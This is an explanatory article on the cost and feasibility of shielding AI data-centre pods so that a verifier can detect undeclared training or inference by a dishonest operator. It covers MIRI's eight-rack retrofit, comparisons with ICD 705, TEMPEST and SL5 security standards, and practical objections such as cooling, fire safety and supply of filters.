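A wide perimeter is simpler but reveals little about the work inside. Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place in one of Google's largest pods without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

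An inference pod needs optical conversion on only a handful of links to stop signals hidden in the light, while a pod used for pre-training needs hundreds of fast transceivers. At an illustrative price of $500 each, 500 transceivers would cost $250,000, more than MIRI's highest estimate for all the other parts of the retrofit. Passive splitters that sample the traffic at random are less disruptive, but they don't remove a hidden signal from the light.

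Training across several data centres is even harder to protect, because the fibres between them also need securing. When a reader raised this, Cankaya suggested securing each site separately and having the verifier check links at random, so that the operator could not predict which ones would be checked. He expects future sites to be large enough that few developers will need to split pre-training across several.

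### The eight-rack retrofit

MIRI's example puts the perimeter around a pod of eight NVIDIA racks. The table goes roughly from the floor to the ceiling.

| Part | What it blocks or detects |
|---|---|
| Tempered glass plate under each rack | Tunnels and holes drilled from below |
| Metal plate on top of the glass | Radio through the floor |
| Vibration mounts, and air gaps between racks | Ultrasound in metal and concrete |
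| Metal sheets between racks | Short-range radio and airborne ultrasound |
| Transparent tank in which the coolant falls through air | Sound in the water, and fibres hidden in the pipes |
| Grounding for the pipes and the water | Electrical signals in the coolant |
| Filters and added noise on 64 power cables | Signals on the mains supply |
| Optical conversion on the data cables | Hidden signals in the light, and sound picked up by the fibre |
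| Metal walls and ceiling, with bent ducts and honeycomb vents | Radio, light and airborne sound |
| Radio jammers aimed at the racks, with antennas behind them | Radio that gets past the metal |
| Ultrasonic jammers and microphones | Airborne ultrasound |
| Guards, cameras and motion sensors around the site | People carrying data or planting devices |

The steel for the walls and ceiling is cheap. MIRI allows for 68 square metres of it, 1 mm thick, which is enough for a room about 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.7 metres high. This steel weighs 534 kg and costs $310 to $445. Most of the enclosure's cost is in making the panels.

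Some parts depend on how the verifier monitors the pod. Metal sheets between the racks achieve little if the racks can exchange the same data over ordinary untapped cables. The optical conversion stays cheap only if the enclosure also contains the switches and storage that the pod needs to serve users, because otherwise their much faster links have to cross the wall too.

Where conversion is too expensive, MIRI suggests connecting one sensor to many fibres in random order and looking for light outside the declared signal. The operator would not know exactly what the sensor could detect, which would deter hidden signals but not remove them.

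Electrical safety requires an earth wire on each rack, and this wire leaves the pod with the power cable. A signal could follow it out, so installers would have to bond it to the wall where it crosses. MIRI calls it trivial to break the electrical contact between the racks and the enclosure, but the earth wire complicates this. The design also needs jammers outside the wall, or much better shielding, to stop a receiver in the corridor from picking up signals.

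### What to install first

If time were short, MIRI would first defend against radio signals from ordinary components and signals in power cables, two channels that need no hidden hardware. The verifier would add other defences as factories made more of the necessary parts and as it suspected more elaborate cheating. Cankaya likewise recommends prioritising look-through jamming and better power filters.

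The filters may not be the top priority, because they let through most of the signals that software can produce. They are more useful against a hidden transmitter operating at higher frequencies and against the ripple from server power supplies. Against software alone, adding noise to the cables and smoothing the load with energy storage would help the verifier more.

Although an undeclared fibre is hidden hardware, the search for one also belongs near the start, because checking the wall openings for loose strands costs little.

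Cankaya proposes a similar sequence for the taps. A verifier would start at the edge of the data centre, then add the storage links over several months to a year. Tapping the links between accelerators might take several years, because manufacturers would have to make many more optical parts.

### The parts estimate

MIRI estimates that the parts for one pod would cost about $35,000 to $150,000. A pod's eight racks cost $32 million at $4 million each, so the parts would add 0.1% to 0.5% to the cost of the racks. The parts for all 347 pods would cost $12 million to $52 million. These prices assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so a first prototype would cost more per pod.

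Power filters account for most of the uncertainty in the cost estimate. Manufacturers make TEMPEST-grade filters largely by hand and to order, so today's prices are a poor guide to what a factory could charge for thousands of identical ones. For the low end of the range, MIRI added up the cost of a filter's main components and doubled it to allow for assembly and testing.

The totals depend heavily on the price of a filter. If the verifier spent the whole $35,000 on filters for the 64 cables, it could pay only $547 for each, and the whole $150,000 would allow $2,344. At $5,000 each, the filters alone would cost $320,000, or 1% of the price of the racks.

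Much of this expense might be avoidable if the enclosure contained the equipment that divides the supply among the racks, because one or two large filters could then replace the 64 small ones. A pod that draws a megawatt at 400 volts needs about 1,440 amperes per phase, well within the range of existing filters. The operator would also have far fewer cables on which to send separate signals. But electricians would have to rewire the pod, and MIRI has not priced this option.

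### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only parts, not installation, guards, inspections, downtime or the hardware that inspectors destroy. MIRI says reliable access control needs staff around the facility, probably including trained guards.

Downtime could be the most expensive of these. Cankaya values 50 billion tokens at $100,000, or $2 per million. MIRI's pod would produce about that many in a day at 1,000 tokens per GPU per second, so two days without the pod would cost more than the highest estimate for the parts.

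The next table gives an illustrative first-year budget for a site with 347 pods. The assumptions about downtime and guards are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | MIRI's highest estimate | $52 million |
| Lost output during installation | Each pod stops for a week | $243 million |
| Teardowns | Ten racks every quarter, all destroyed | $160 million |
| Guards | 20 posts, each needing five people at $100,000 a year | $10 million |
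| Total | | $465 million |

The total is about 4% of the racks' $11.1 billion cost, excluding the installers' wages. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the whole verification system below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. The example meets the first limit but not the second. Installing the defences during construction would avoid most of the lost output, and taking apart selected components instead of whole racks would reduce the losses from teardowns.

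### How governments and AI companies guard secrets

Governments have long built secure rooms for secret material. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, and every opening for air, power or fire suppression must preserve it. Builders may include windows only where safety codes require them, and must shield them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff have locked secret material in approved containers, or within five minutes if any is outside them.

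These rooms also need protection under the TEMPEST rules on emissions. Thiergart and colleagues list radio shielding, separate power conditioning to hide the servers' activity from anyone watching the power line, and a ban on wireless devices. For the most sensitive racks, they add NSA 94-106, a US specification for shielded enclosures. Some enclosures designed to meet this specification weaken radio signals by the 100 dB mentioned earlier.

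Published prices for such protection are hard to find. An undated text from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calls TEMPEST certification for private companies "extremely expensive" and says the expense led to a cheaper, somewhat less secure standard called ZONE.

A newer scale for AI companies ranks defences by the attacker they can withstand. The research organisation RAND introduced it in a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. Leaked emissions matter at the top of the scale, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes them among the routes that an attacker might use.

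The *SL5 Standard* (Thiergart and colleagues, first draft, March 2026) sets building and equipment requirements for level 5. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. It requires rooms that follow an applicable part of ICD 705, with TEMPEST protection, and NSA 94-106 enclosures for the racks that handle the most sensitive models. The draft leaves open whether those racks need the full shielding or a reduced version, and whether to isolate them by rack, room or building. It contains no cost figures.

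Ordinary data centres do much less. Outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that its secret designs make it hard for independent researchers to study.

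NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, put the SL5 work and a RAND standard for level 3 on the agenda of a July workshop. It also invited comments until 25 September on a draft guide, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

### When the owner is the suspect

Rooms built to keep out spies rely on distance and guards. Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, an article about one manufacturer's filters, explains that stray radio signals travel poorly. Most equipment that handles secret data therefore sits in a normal building, where physical security keeps eavesdroppers away. Signals on cables are a greater concern because they can travel far beyond the building. Distance and guards offer less protection against a dishonest operator, which employs the guards and can put a receiver in the next rack.

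The filters in the article are also suited to a different threat. They work best from 10 or 100 kHz upwards, depending on the site, so a dishonest operator could still use lower frequencies to leak data.

Another weakness is that the *SL5 Standard* lets a company's own security chief approve its rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance even when the company wants to be secure. Under an AI agreement, the party under suspicion would be certifying itself. An honest owner would repair damage such as a bent door seal, but a dishonest owner might cause it deliberately.

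The standard includes a hard limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold a model. But companies would set that limit to stop theft of the weights, so it could still let through plenty of text from a secret job.

The sources also disagree somewhat about speed. Cankaya wants equipment that a verifier can install in weeks or months, while Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the kind of facilities they describe at short notice. Part of the difference comes from how much leakage each accepts. Cankaya writes that existing secure rooms aim for leakage much closer to zero, and that their builders have had little reason to plan for mass production.

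The two approaches could still share costs. A company that builds shielded rooms to protect its models has already paid for much of the metal shielding a verifier would need. The verifier could add its own jammers, seals and inspections, but it would have to test the walls itself and repeat the tests after every repair.

### Practical objections

Cooling is the most obvious difficulty. Liquid removes most of the heat from the newest racks, but some still leaves in the air. If a pod gives off 150 kilowatts this way and the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, the fans have to move about 8 cubic metres of air a second. At 3 metres a second, the inlet and outlet each need about 2.8 square metres of honeycomb. The ducts, with their two right-angle bends, need the same cross-section. Racks that use liquid for nearly all their cooling would need much smaller openings.

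Power filters take up space, waste some power as heat and leak a small current, according to Power Systems Design. If 64 filters each leak some current to earth, the total may trip the safety devices that cut the power when they detect a fault.

Opening a door for maintenance breaks the barrier. At the earlier estimate of about ten repair visits a day across the site, technicians would enter each pod roughly once every five weeks. A small lobby with two interlocking doors would keep at least one door closed at all times. The *SL5 Standard* already requires such lobbies at room entrances to stop people from following others in. A lobby for a shielded pod would also need radio seals on both doors.

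The retrofit is more disruptive than later repairs because installers have to put glass, metal and vibration mounts under racks that weigh more than a tonne each and have pipes and cables attached. New pods would be far easier to protect than pods already in use.

MIRI's design does not deal with fire safety. A metal room inside a larger hall needs its own smoke detectors and fire suppression, and the suppression pipes create another opening to protect. Thiergart and colleagues list shared fire suppression, power and cooling among their unsolved problems. Doors also have to let people out quickly and firefighters in. A dishonest operator could set off a false fire alarm to get equipment past the guards, so the parties would need rules for inspecting a pod after every emergency.

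The supply of power filters could delay a large programme. One million GPUs in pods like MIRI's would need about 111,000 filters, which the industry builds mostly by hand. MIRI notes that the filters' components are already mass-produced, so the main obstacle is assembly and testing.

Taps inside large training clusters face a worse shortage. Cankaya counts one optical switch for each pod of 256 accelerators, to choose which fibre to sample. His starting figure of 15 million accelerators would require about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and he cites a forecast of more than 50,000 by 2029. His published total of 390,600 switches matches the 100 million accelerators he expects by 2027.

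The operator has reason to object to the equipment as well as its cost, because MIRI's design surrounds the servers with the antennas, microphones and power sensors a spy would want. Cankaya wants to limit what the sensors can send, and wants the whole system to leave the data centre no less secure than before. He also worries that someone could slip counterfeit taps in among the genuine ones, and suggests watching the devices throughout their journey to the site.

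Even a properly inspected device could leak secrets through its power cable. Cankaya lists the power supply for taps and auditing computers as an open problem. The operator could reduce the risk by filtering those cables itself and building its own metal wall outside the verifier's. Each side would then control one barrier, and the extra wall would also make it harder for the operator's signals to escape.

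### Prototypes, tests and criticism

After MIRI published the design in May 2026, Cankaya wrote a working draft that still listed demonstrations of jamming, enclosures suitable for mass production and attacks by a test team as work to be done. Amodo's one-rack pilot covers network taps, not this retrofit. Governments and companies may have done relevant work in secret, and Cankaya expects published research to be only a small part of what exists.

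Designs for new buildings also still need prototypes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites that run models behind one-way data links, with fixed software and little physical access. According to the report, builders could use proven technology today, and it calls for detailed design work and prototypes. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would make them impractical for many other users.

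Public criticism of Cankaya's plan has focused on the wider verification system. One reader commented on the draft that exact replay would burden honest work and push it onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that his own tests had given repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

Another objection readers raised is that a cheater could hide among false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. This applies equally to the physical defences, but a prototype could at least measure how often the sensors in a working pod raise false alarms.

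A reader also pointed out that the scheme fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and treats tracking chips as a separate problem that is more political than technical.

Cankaya proposes testing the physical defences by having a team of attackers try to run undeclared work on the monitored machines at a significant scale and get the results out. The attackers could begin with software on unmodified servers, then add hidden hardware once the defenders had stopped the software attacks. That order would test the cheapest part of MIRI's plan first and show whether a verifier in a hurry could rely on it.
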